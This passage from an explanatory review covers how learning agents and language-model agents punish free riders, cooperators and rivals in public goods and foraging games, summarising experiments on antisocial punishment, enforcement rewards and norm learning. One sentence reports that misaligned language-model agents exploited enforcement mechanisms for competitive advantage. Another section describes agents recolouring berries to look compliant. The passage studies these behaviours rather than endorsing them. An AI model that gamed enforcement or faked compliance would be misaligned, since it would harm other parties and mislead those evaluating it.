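The earlier case where player 2 spends 5 tokens to fine player 4, the free rider, shows how this can be profitable. The game lasts four more rounds on average. If player 4 kept free riding without being fined, it would earn 12 tokens more per round than by contributing, or an average of 48 over the rest of the game.

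Suppose player 4 can spend 5 tokens to fine player 2 back. If this stops player 2 from punishing, player 4 ends up 43 tokens ahead. If it fails, player 4 loses the 5 tokens and perhaps 3 more, from free riding once more and earning 29 instead of 32. The fine is worthwhile even if it works only one time in five. So fining a cooperator is an investment for player 4, as fining the free rider was for player 2.

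Such a counter-fine is both antisocial punishment and deterrence. It would be spite only if player 4 wanted player 2 to lose tokens regardless of what player 2 did next. As with people, a counter-fine after the final round would be better evidence of spite, provided the evaluator had ruled out habit.

In an evolutionary model by Janssen and Bushman, cited by Hauser and colleagues, punishment did much less for cooperation when defectors could retaliate. There is less evidence about learning agents, partly because researchers often don't give them the information they would need to retaliate. When Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents decided whether to punish, they saw only whether the two players had cooperated or defected in the previous round. They couldn't see who had fined whom, so they couldn't learn to fine those who had fined them. Rand and Nowak's players couldn't retaliate either, because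 they met only once and all punished at the same time. The absence of retaliation in these studies is therefore not evidence that agents with a longer memory wouldn't retaliate.

### Disagreement about the norm

In the remaining case, each agent is trying to enforce a standard, but the standards conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that different developers train separately and that meet only after deployment. Each agent may have learned a reasonable idea of cooperation that the other doesn't share.

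Their simplest example is a repeated game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

| Both choose | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives more to whoever gets less. If the players could choose by a coin toss they both see, they would earn 3 and 1.5 on average, the highest product of the two payoffs. Economists have defended all three goals, so neither developer has made an obvious mistake by choosing one of them.

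In Stastny and colleagues' definition, a norm includes the behaviour it calls for, a rule for detecting violations and a policy for punishing them. A player with a Bach norm can punish a violation simply by continuing to choose Bach, which leaves the violator with nothing. A player with a Stravinsky norm can likewise punish by continuing to choose Stravinsky. If player 1 has the Bach norm and player 2 the Stravinsky norm, each complies with their own norm in every round and punishes the other for violating it. Both earn nothing, although both would have been better off if they had shared either norm.

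Stastny and colleagues also modified the Coins game that Lerer and Peysakhovich had used. In the new version, the players must collect some coins together, and one player benefits more from these than the other. Other coins belong to a single player. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total payoff. An agent whose objective also includes equality would let the disadvantaged player take one of its own coins now and then, but an agent that only maximises the total would treat that move as a defection.

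Stastny and colleagues generalised Lerer and Peysakhovich's method so that a developer can choose what counts as cooperation, such as the largest total or the most equal outcome. Two agents with different settings can each treat the other's cooperation as a violation and punish it. In their experiments, methods that usually produce cooperation failed in games where agents can disagree in this way.

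Calling this punishment antisocial or misdirected assumes that one of the two standards is in force. When the agents share no norm, an evaluator who scores their fines against one developer's standard will find that the other developer's agent punishes cooperators. The evaluator could instead score each agent against the norm it was trained on, and check whether it stops punishing when its partner complies with that norm. An agent that stops is enforcing a standard, and the disagreement is not evidence of spite. Self-interest is harder to rule out, because in the example player 1 earns most under the norm that favours the larger total, and player 2 under the norm that favours equality. Either could be using a principle to justify pursuing its own interest.

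Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to train agents that accept several norms, or definitions of cooperation, and look for one that their partner also accepts. This significantly increased cooperation in their experiments, but a flexible agent can be exploited. If player 2 will accept either Bach or Stravinsky and player 1 insists on Bach, player 2 earns 1 per round instead of 2. Player 1's developer then has a reason to train an agent that never gives way. If both developers do this, the agents again punish each other in every round.

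## Do language-model agents punish the right targets?

The agents described so far learned from the rewards of the game they played. A language-model agent instead reads a text description of the game and writes its move. In the experiments below, the models received no further training, so any tendency to punish came from their earlier training or from the prompt.

We might expect a language model trained on text about free riders and fines to fine free riders. Testing this requires letting the model fine cooperators too, which few experiments have done.

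### Fines for high contributors

Teo's working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) repeated the public goods game from the 16-city experiment with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in September 2024. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Four copies of the same model played together for ten rounds. After contributing, each agent saw the other three's contributions and could assign each of them 0 to 10 punishment points, at the same price as in the original experiment.

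Teo's targeting slope is the regression slope of punishment received on the target's contribution. A slope of 0.62 means a player who contributed 10 tokens more than another received about 6 more units of punishment on average. A negative slope means low contributors received more punishment.

| Parameters | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round 1 | Correlation of punishment received with punishment given next round | Change in final-round contribution when agents could punish |
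|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 | −2.20 |
| 3 billion | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −2.32 |
| 7 billion | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 | −1.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 | −2.18 |
| 32 billion | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.51 |

At three of the six sizes, the agents punished high contributors more. At two they showed almost no pattern, and at the largest they punished low contributors more. Teo draws no conclusion about the effect of size and gives no standard errors for the slopes.

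You cannot always tell from the slope's sign whether punishment is antisocial, because that depends on what the punisher contributed. Suppose four players contribute 20, 12, 8 and 0 tokens. If the full contributor fines only the player who put in 12, the slope is slightly positive, but the fine is not antisocial because the target contributed less than the punisher. The slope is slightly negative if the free rider fines only the player who put in 8, even though that fine is antisocial.

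The smaller models may also have mistaken the punishment points for grades. An agent that did so might give each player half a point per token contributed, because contributions ran from 0 to 20 and points from 0 to 10. If Teo's measure adds up the points from all three players, three such agents would produce a slope of 1.5, close to the 1.5-billion model's first-round slope of 1.41. Teo did not test this explanation, but it could be tested by asking the same model to hand out rewards on the same scale. If high contributors got more points in both cases, the model was probably grading them.

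### Was it retaliation?

In the 16-city experiment, people who had received more fines in one round tended to give out more antisocial punishment in the next. Teo's agents showed little sign of such retaliation. The correlations between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next lay between −0.13 and 0.12, so punishment received explained less than 2% of the variation in punishment given. The 1.5-billion and 14-billion models also targeted high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been fined. Teo concludes that these models punish high contributors by reflex.

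This is good evidence that retaliation did not cause the positive slopes, but much weaker evidence that the models would not retaliate if they could. The punishment prompt that Teo prints lists the current round's contributions but not the fines an agent has received, so the agent can hardly retaliate for them. The prompt also states that targets won't know who punished them. People in the original experiment did not know who had fined them either, but they knew that they had been fined.

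The 7-billion-parameter model does not fit Teo's account of a reflex present from the start, because it punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game. Since the printed prompt includes no information about earlier rounds, the change probably came from differences in the contributions the agents were responding to, or from noise.

### Why the fines didn't help

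In Teo's main comparison, the option to punish did not raise contributions for models of any size. In Teo's human benchmark data, the same option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Punishing high contributors gives nobody a reason to contribute more, which could explain the result for some of the models. But the 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more than high contributors, and its contributions did not rise either.

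Another possible reason is that the agents had too little information to learn from the fines. The prompts that Teo prints for the contribution decision list an agent's past earnings but not its fines, so the agents may have seen their earnings fall without learning why.

Teo called the fine a "deduction" in the main comparison, and also tried "fee", "points" and "punishment" with four of the models. No word consistently raised or lowered contributions. With "fee", the 7-billion model contributed slightly more in the final round than without punishment (16.0 tokens compared with 15.6), the only such case among the four wordings.

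Teo cautions that the slopes need replication because they changed direction with model size and varied substantially with the wording. Teo also notes that the program that read the agents' answers recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

Teo expects these false zeros to have little effect on the slopes. If they occurred at random, they would shrink a slope without changing its sign. With a third of the answers unreadable, a true slope of 0.6 would appear as 0.4. Some of the differences between model sizes could therefore reflect how well each model followed the answer format.

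### When the only target is a violator

Other experiments measure how often models punish a violator when the violator is the only available target. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested models from five families, released between May 2024 and April 2025. In each family, they compared a version that reasons explicitly, in steps, before answering with one that does not.

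In one game, each model gave its partner 50 points and got nothing back. In another, it watched one player take 30 points from another player, who lost 50. In both games, the model could then pay to remove 30 points from the offender. Each model made each decision 100 times.

| Models (without / with reasoning) | Punished when wronged itself | Punished when another player was wronged |
|---|---|---|
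| GPT-4o / o1 | 13% / 4% | 98% / 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100% / 74% | 100% / 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 90% / 79% | 95% / 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 92% / 74% | 97% / 100% |
| Qwen3-30B / with extended thinking | 96% / 57% | 100% / 59% |

The reasoning versions punished less in all five families when they were the victims. When someone else was the victim, three families punished less and two punished slightly more. A third game, in which models stated the lowest offer they would accept, also gave mixed results. Li and Shirado's summary that reasoning models consistently reduce norm enforcement is therefore too strong, though it holds for the first game.

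A lower rate of punishment does not imply less spite. The reasoning versions also cooperated less. In the public goods game, for example, o1 contributed in 20% of trials and GPT-4o in 96%. A model that gives more weight to its own points will spend fewer of them on fines, whether the fines are for deterrence or revenge.

GPT-4o's two punishment rates are more informative. It rarely punished a partner who had failed to return its favour, but nearly always punished a player who had taken somebody else's points. If its fines came from a desire to avenge its own losses, it should have punished the partner more often. People in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues spent more to punish trustees who had cheated them than trustees who had cheated a bystander. But the offences in GPT-4o's two games also differed, and it may have treated taking points as a violation and failing to return a favour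 as permissible.

The agents that Cross and colleagues tested also ran on GPT-4o. They punished a selfish player less often when a later partner would not learn of it. In the game with that partner, the partner sent the agents money and they decided how much to return. Agents that had punished returned 55% on average, and the others returned 45%. A generally spiteful agent would probably return less. However, each agent's prompt gave it a persona with a background and personality, which could have shaped both decisions. The model may have been consistently playing a fair-minded character.

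Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, found that their agents' third-party punishment varied systematically with how unequal the outcome was and how much it cost to punish. An agent enforcing a fairness norm would respond to both, but so would one that simply dislikes inequality.

### Choosing rewards over fines

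Agents that can reward as well as punish have another way to support cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose either a group that allowed rewards and punishments or one that allowed neither. Members of the first group received 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend. A token spent on a reward gave another member one token, and a token spent on punishment took three away. The experiments ran between January and March 2025 on models released in 2024 and early 2025.

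Most models without explicit reasoning joined the sanctioning group almost every time, as people had in an earlier experiment with a similar design. But people had used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model used more rewards than punishments. The ratio of punishments to rewards was 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.06 for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for GPT-4o. The highest ratio, 0.88, came from a single run of o3-mini with high reasoning effort. Llama contributed an average of 18.7 tokens per round, compared with 18.3 for people.

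Rewards are a weak deterrent at these exchange rates. In a group of seven, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets about 4.6 back, so free riding gains about 15.4. Six points of punishment would remove 18 tokens and cancel that gain. Rewards would cancel it only if each contributor received about 16 tokens more than the free rider. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether the models understand deterrence or simply prefer positive interactions.

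The agents' preference for rewards is some evidence against general spite, because an agent that valued other players' losses would not normally pay to make them richer. But it does not show whom the agents punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' main comparison gives the ratio of punishments to rewards, without matching punishments to their targets' contributions.

The ratio also depends on how many violators the agents could punish. With DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama, contributions were almost never 5 tokens or less, so the agents had few free riders to punish. With o1-mini, 69% of contributions were that low, but the agents chose the sanctioning group only 28% of the time, and free riders in the other group could not be punished.

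### Rules that agents write for themselves

Language-model agents can also decide in advance who should be punished. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025. Six agents played a public goods game, a trading game or a game on a grid. In one condition, they could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote. In another, the experimenters gave them rules from an automated search that repeatedly rewrote a set of rules and kept versions that scored well in simulation.

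The search produced three rules for the public goods game. Each agent should contribute all 10 tokens, announce that it will do so, and spend one token, but no more than one per round, to punish a player who contributed less in the previous round. The third rule directs punishment at violators and limits its severity.

None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules adopted a rule telling agents to pay to punish one another. Instead, 29 groups adopted administrative penalties, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little. The simulation did not carry out those deductions, so the rules depended on voluntary compliance. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a self-governing group's reluctance to authorise sanctions against its own members.

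The evidence for that reluctance is narrower than the total of 30 groups suggests, because ten of them played the trading game, which had no action for punishing another player. The breakdown also counts adopted rules rather than proposals, so it cannot establish Niranjani and colleagues' stronger claim that no agent proposed peer punishment. Agents that expect an authority to enforce their rules have little reason to take on enforcement themselves.

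It is also unclear whether punishment explains why the groups with evolved rules did better in the public goods game. They averaged 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules, but the instruction to contribute everything could have produced much of that difference by itself. Niranjani and colleagues report a conflict score of zero in every public goods run. In their appendix, they define this score as the share of tokens spent on punishment, which would mean that nobody punished anyone, but in the main text they define it as free riding within teams.

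A rule can also become wrong when the game changes. Niranjani and colleagues kept the evolved rules but lowered the multiplier on the common pool from 1.5 to 0.75. If all six agents then contribute 10 tokens, each gets back only 7.5, so the group does better when everyone contributes nothing. The rules still required agents to contribute 10 and punish anyone who did not. Groups with these rules scored lowest, at 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that wrote their own and 0.513 for groups without rules. An agent that followed the evolved rules would have enforced the group's norm by punishing the agents whose behaviour was better for the group.

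### What the target reveals about the motive

Of these experiments, Teo's provides the most direct evidence about targets. It rules out some motives for some models, but leaves several possible for each. In the first round, whoever contributes least has the most tokens, so an agent that fines the leader out of rivalry would fine the same low contributors as a norm enforcer. The 32-billion-parameter model's negative slope is therefore consistent with either motive.

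The positive first-round slopes of the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models fit neither. They don't fit general spite well either, since an agent that wants everyone to lose has no reason to punish high contributors more than others. General spite or random answers would both produce a slope near zero, like those of the two models that showed almost no pattern. The positive slopes could come from hostility towards high contributors or from a misunderstanding of the task.

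An evaluator could apply the tests described earlier by editing the prompt, for example to announce a last round, but the tests work only if the model uses the new information. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model that it was playing the final round, the model contributed its usual amount at every temperature (the setting for randomness in its answers) except one. If such a model also kept fining free riders in the final round, it might be ignoring the round number rather than seeking retribution.

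Results from older language models may be a poor guide to how newer ones retaliate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which older models were more forgiving than people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It tested six recent models, including some from Google's Gemini 3 family, which first appeared in November 2025. All six consistently defected in single-round social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The benchmark has no separate punishment stage, so it does not show whom these models would fine.

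More defection would also affect the usual measure of antisocial punishment, which counts fines on players who contributed at least as much as the punisher. If an agent contributes nothing, all its fines count as antisocial, even those aimed at other free riders. A newer model that fined exactly the same players as GPT-4o but contributed less would therefore appear more antisocial.

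## What do agents learn when they are rewarded for punishing violators?

The language models in these experiments were not rewarded for punishing. Designers who train agents from scratch can add an enforcement reward, a bonus for punishing violators that usually comes with a penalty for punishing anyone else. To give this reward, the designer needs a way to tell violators from other agents. In one influential design, the environment marks agents that break the rule. In another, agents have to infer the rule from what other agents punish.

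### Marking the violators

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which eight agents at a time forage for berries of 24 colours. A berry is normally worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has little chance of learning which one poisoned it. Food is plentiful, which removes the rivalry that led agents in Gathering to shoot each other.

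In some populations, eating a pink berry is taboo. An agent that eats one is marked with a colour change that other agents can see but it cannot. Any agent can fire a punishing beam at any other. With each hit, the punisher loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, the punisher also gains 35 points and the mark disappears.

| Target of the hit | Punisher | Target | Group total |
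|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Even a correct hit initially lowers the group's total score by 20 points. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every later berry, so the hit makes up for the initial loss if it spares an agent that penalty on seven berries.

Köster and colleagues compare this arrangement to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could publicly declare an act unlawful but ordinary citizens enforced the law. In the simulation, the environment fills the law speaker's role by marking violators, and its marks are always correct. If it marked innocent agents, punishers would get the same 15 points for hitting them.

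### How sure does a punisher have to be?

Suppose an agent believes with probability *p* that its target bears a mark. Its expected gain from a hit is

15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 20,

which is positive when *p* exceeds 20/35, or about 0.57. This threshold is the fee for punishing divided by the bonus, so a designer can make agents more cautious by raising the fee. With a fee of 5 points instead of 20, an agent would profit from hitting anyone with more than a one-in-seven chance of bearing a mark. Köster and colleagues set a high cost for this reason, to avoid making punishment too attractive.

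The threshold rises when we count the berries an agent misses while chasing and aiming. If those berries are worth *c* points, *p* has to exceed (20 + *c*)/35.

| Berries missed during the chase | Confidence needed by a healthy agent | Confidence needed by a poisoned agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 4 | Not worth it even if certain | 0.69 |

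A healthy agent does better to let a violator go, even a known one, if punishing it would mean missing four berries. A poisoned agent gives up less when it leaves its food to punish, so the agents that gain the most from enforcing the taboo are those that recently broke it.

The odds that a target is marked matter most at the start of training, when agents fire at random, because an agent that can read the marks rarely has to guess. If all 24 colours are equally common, agents eat whatever they find and nobody has hit anyone yet, an agent must eat 20 berries before it has a 57% chance of bearing a mark. Until then, firing at random loses points on average.

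### Enforcement comes before compliance

The agents first learned to avoid hitting unmarked agents. In the 15 populations of 12 agents that Köster and colleagues trained with the taboo on pink berries, these hits soon became less frequent. They declined fastest in populations without any taboo, where no hit could earn a bonus. Köster and colleagues didn't add random errors to the agents' aim, as many simulations do, so any misdirected punishment came from the agents' own exploration and imperfect learning.

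Hits on marked agents, by contrast, rose steeply as agents learned to find and shoot violators, then declined. The number of taboo berries eaten fell at the same time, so hits declined because there were fewer violators to punish, not because agents were losing interest in punishing. Agents learned to avoid pink berries only after others had learned to punish them for eating one.

Without a taboo, agents spent as much time poisoned at the end of training as at the beginning. With the taboo, they learned to avoid the poison because violations brought a prompt fine of 35 points, whereas the poison itself caused a delayed loss of 3 points per berry. The group eventually earned more in total, even after subtracting all the points lost to punishment.

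This is good evidence that rewarding enforcement can teach agents a useful rule, but not that agents will start enforcing rules without such a reward. Köster and colleagues say they supplied "an exogenously determined and hefty reward" for punishing, based on a classification that also came from outside. The punishing agent gets this reward whether or not the violator changes its behaviour.

### Why a pointless taboo helped

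In another 15 populations, Köster and colleagues added a taboo on a harmless berry. They call this a "silly rule", meaning a norm with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The group still loses 20 points with each correct punishment for breaking the taboo, but these punishments prevent no poisoning, so one would expect these populations to do worse.

Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. Populations with the extra taboo earned significantly more than those with only the useful taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The advantage was therefore limited to the middle of training, when agents with only the useful taboo were still learning to avoid poison.

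They attribute this to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so an agent that learns to punish one violation can punish the other. Compliance doesn't transfer, because an agent has to learn to recognise each forbidden berry separately. Two taboos produce more marked agents to practise on. In the simplified case above, blind firing would become worthwhile after ten berries per agent instead of 20. Better enforcement then makes it easier for everyone to learn to avoid the poison.

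Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79), which supports this account. Among populations that also had the harmless taboo, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant, perhaps because all of them punished a lot.

Köster and colleagues also removed agents from their populations and tested them one at a time, with learning switched off. Each agent faced a single object in an empty room for up to 30 steps. Agents from populations with two taboos were quicker to shoot a marked agent and more reluctant to approach a pink berry. But the objects were six berries and a marked agent, never an unmarked one, so the test can't distinguish an agent that has become better at punishing violators from one that shoots anybody it meets. Including an unmarked agent would have been a simple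 way to test whether the violation mattered.

It is also unclear whether the extra practice has to come from a rule. A designer might get the same benefit by marking a few agents at random early in training, which would give the others targets to practice punishing without adding a permanent taboo. The experiment's three conditions (no taboo, one taboo and two taboos) don't settle this.

### Learning the norm from other agents' sanctions

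In most groups, the environment does not infallibly mark violators. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) replaces the marks with a norm classifier, a learned model that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. Each agent trains its own classifier on a public record of everyone's decisions to punish or not.

The record contains an entry for every moment when one agent had another within range of its beam. Let *c* be what the agent with the beam saw, and let *z* be 1 if it fired and 0 if it didn't. The classifier turns *c* into a probability Ψ(*c*) that the group would punish, and training minimises the average of

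−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*)).

If the agent fired, only the first term counts, and the loss is small when the classifier gave firing a high probability. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a prediction of 0.1 gives about 2.3. If the agent did not fire, the second term penalises high predictions in the same way.

The classifier's output then determines a pseudo-reward, which is a reward that the designer adds to what the agent earns in the game. An agent that fires gets

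- +*α* if Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5
- −*β* if Ψ(*c*) is below 0.5

and an agent that doesn't fire gets nothing. In the main experiments, *β* was twice *α*. An agent thus loses more by punishing against the group's pattern than it gains by punishing in line with it, but it loses no pseudo-reward by never punishing at all.

A behaviour can pass the 0.5 threshold even if the group rarely punishes it. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier on samples of 32 decisions to fire and 1,024 decisions not to, and weighted the two kinds of decision equally. A well-trained classifier therefore passes 0.5 whenever the group punishes a behaviour more often than it punishes on average. Suppose red and green agents are equally common, and others fire at them in 2.5% and 1.5% of opportunities. The classifier would give about 0.56 for red and 0.43 for green, so agents would receive a bonus for shooting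 red agents and a penalty for shooting green ones.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a "bandwagon" effect, in which their agents magnify weak patterns that arise by chance in early exploration.

In the berry game, where violators were marked, an agent that misunderstood the rule and shot an innocent neighbour lost 20 points, which would help correct the misunderstanding. Here, the agent's own classifier determines whether it gets the bonus. If the classifier is wrong about the group, the agent earns *α* for the mistake, and only further training of the classifier can correct the error.

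### Did better norms or less punishment raise the returns?

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games where a group has to agree on both what to do and who should do it. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any patch in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone benefits from a field of one colour. But planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the agents prefer different colours. Half get 2 points for red berries and 1 for the others, while the other half get 2 for green. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples, which grow well only if the group removes one of two kinds of pollution and leaves the other alone.

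In both games, an agent's colour shows which work it last did, and it can turn grey if it eats without working, which makes free riders visible. The beam freezes its target for 25 steps. If the target is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps. The shooter loses only the time it takes to fire.

Groups with the classifier and pseudo-reward did better on average than ordinary learning agents in both games, over 20 runs of the harvest and ten of the clean-up. The most common berry came to cover more than half the field on average, and the agents' total returns rose. Those totals included the harm from punishment but not the pseudo-reward, so it did not inflate them.

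Vinitsky and colleagues counted shots to check whether returns had risen simply because the agents punished less. The total was about the same as for ordinary agents in the harvest and higher in the clean-up, so the gain must have come from how agents used the beam. In the harvest, they also measured how much more likely an agent was to be shot when it was grey, the free riders' colour, or the colour of the second most common berry, than when it was the colour of the most common berry. These differences gave agents a reason to plant the most common colour.

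That is some of the best evidence that an enforcement reward can improve learning agents' choice of whom to punish. But results varied widely around the average, and at least one run fell back into complete free riding late in training.

Enforcement by colour also gave agents a reason to look compliant. In an earlier version of the harvest, when one colour already dominated the field, agents could find little to replant, so they turned grey and others took them for free riders. The agents learned to recolour berries rapidly just to keep their own colour. Vinitsky and colleagues removed this behaviour by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform. They could do this because they could see what the agents were doing and change the rules of the simulation, but designers working outside a simulation might have to accept the wasted work.

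### When the classifier keeps learning

In the main experiments, each classifier stopped learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. Vinitsky and colleagues chose the cutoff by checking when classifier accuracy passed 0.9 in a trial run. When they let the classifiers keep learning in the clean-up game, returns rose sharply at first and then decayed.

They offer two possible explanations but could not establish which is right. One is that free riding disappears faster than random firing does, so most of the remaining shots hit cooperators and the classifier learns to recommend punishing them. The other is that once nobody free rides, the classifier gets no new examples of free riders being punished, so it forgets how to recognise them and free riding returns.

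The equal weighting of the samples makes the first explanation more plausible. Suppose everyone in view is a cooperator and agents occasionally fire by accident. The scenes where they fired look like the scenes where they didn't, so the classifier's best estimate is 0.5 for all of them. The pseudo-reward counts 0.5 as disapproval, so a tiny fluctuation in the data is enough to determine whether an agent gains *α* or loses *β* for shooting a cooperator. Agents that respond to the bonus will shoot more cooperators, and the classifier will then learn from those shots. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happened. A designer could check by tracking the classifier's output for working agents as returns decline.

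If this is the cause, an enforcement reward can lead to antisocial punishment because enforcement succeeded. The agents would be punishing cooperators to earn a bonus, not to harm them.

Freezing the classifier avoids the decay, but the agents' idea of a violation then stays as it was when the designer froze it. If the game changed so that both kinds of pollution needed cleaning, the agents would still earn bonuses for punishing half the cleaners. The language-model groups with evolved rules had a similar problem when contributing to the common pool stopped being worthwhile.

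### A norm that nobody prefers

Some groups in the harvest settled on blue berries, which no agent likes best. A simple calculation shows why such a norm can last. A field of one colour grows three times as fast as an even mix. Suppose the agents eat every berry that grows and share them equally. If an agent's share from an even mix is one unit of berries, its points would be as follows.

| Field | Agent that prefers red | Agent that prefers green |
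|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 6 |

Agreeing on blue is far better than not agreeing at all. But in this simplified case, switching to red would double the reward of half the group and leave the other half's reward unchanged once the switch was complete. No agent can make the switch alone. The first to plant red would slow the growth of the blue berries, turn red and risk punishment from agents whose classifiers had learned to label blue as approved.

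Those agents would be enforcing the group's norm correctly, and an evaluator who measured only whether punishment fell on violators would give them a perfect score. Agents receive the pseudo-reward for agreeing with the group's past sanctions, regardless of how much they earn or how fairly they share the earnings.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms in some games. They consider this an advantage for modelling human societies, which have plenty of unsavoury norms, but it is a more serious problem for anyone deploying such agents. Because the classifier judges a single image, it can learn to condemn any visible feature that happens to correlate with being punished. If agents of one make happened to be punished slightly more often early on, the bonus could turn that accident into a norm against them. The resulting log would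 resemble group-specific spite, even though the agents had agreed on whom to punish.

### Shooting a rival for an apple

As in Gathering, an agent can also gain food by shooting a competitor. If the target complied with the norm, the agent loses *β* in pseudo-reward, but the shot still benefits the agent whenever the expected gain in food exceeds *β* plus the value of the time it takes.

In the clean-up game, an apple is worth 1 point and the penalty *β* was 2, so an agent had to expect more than two extra apples to profit from abusing punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues then set both *α* and *β* to 0.9, which made abuse profitable for a single extra apple. Returns fell slightly but remained above those of ordinary learning agents.

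The penalty was even smaller in the harvest, where *β* was 0.4 and a berry was worth 1 or 2 points. If we ignore the time it took to fire, an agent would have gained on average by shooting a compliant neighbour for a 50% chance at an ordinary berry. This could explain some of the shooting in the main harvest results, although the published totals don't separate shots for food from shots at violators.

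Rivalry can also shape the norm that agents learn. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may first have learned a pattern as simple as shooting agents that might compete for a visible berry. If so, they would have learned to label shooting rivals as approved, and the pseudo-reward would have started reinforcing it. The classifiers' high accuracy doesn't rule this out, because shots fired out of rivalry can be as predictable as sanctions.

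Ye and Steinhardt (2026) report in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms for competitive advantage, without being trained or prompted to do so.

### Learning norms without punishing

An agent might not need to see punishment to learn a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer rules from what others do, on the assumption that most of them comply with a shared set of norms. The agents start with a list of candidate rules and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each:

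*P*(norm | behaviour) ∝ *P*(behaviour | norm) × *P*(norm).

Behaviour that looks contrary to self-interest is especially informative about whether a rule exists. Suppose an agent gives a 5% probability to a rule against taking apples from another's territory, then sees somebody walk past such an apple. If the agent would expect this 95% of the time under the rule and 20% of the time otherwise, the probability of the rule rises to 20%. After three independent observations in total, it reaches 85%.

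Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their agents learn norms from orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error. The norms also survived when new agents replaced experienced ones. Much of the speed comes from the designer giving the agents a language for writing rules and a model of how agents plan. The classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues starts without either.

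These agents comply because they incur an internal penalty when they break a norm they believe in, so their designer doesn't have to reward any agent for harming violators. But an agent without that penalty could still free ride on the others, and being able to recognise a norm doesn't give them a reason to punish the free rider. As with learning from sanctions, an agent that infers norms from common behaviour can also learn a bad norm as easily as a good one.

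*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends this approach and claims that agents trained with methods such as multi-agent reinforcement learning cannot recognise existing norms or understand their deeper functions. The claim about recognising norms is too strong, given how well the classifiers predicted their groups' sanctions. The claim about understanding their functions fits the harvest better. The classifiers could learn that planting red was punishable in a blue field, but they did not represent why a field of one colour was useful, or that red would have worked as well.

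### Can current models read a group's sanctions?

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn an unfamiliar norm from public sanctions. The model controls a newcomer who has errands to run in a small community, such as a café. The community follows one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or how to queue. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch and experiment, then must complete new errands without ever breaking the norm.

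Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 55.3% of episodes in the setting where it had learned the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% of episodes when told the norm, so the errands themselves were not the main obstacle. People reached 88%, but that figure takes the best performance on each of 25 norms, so it doesn't measure typical human performance.

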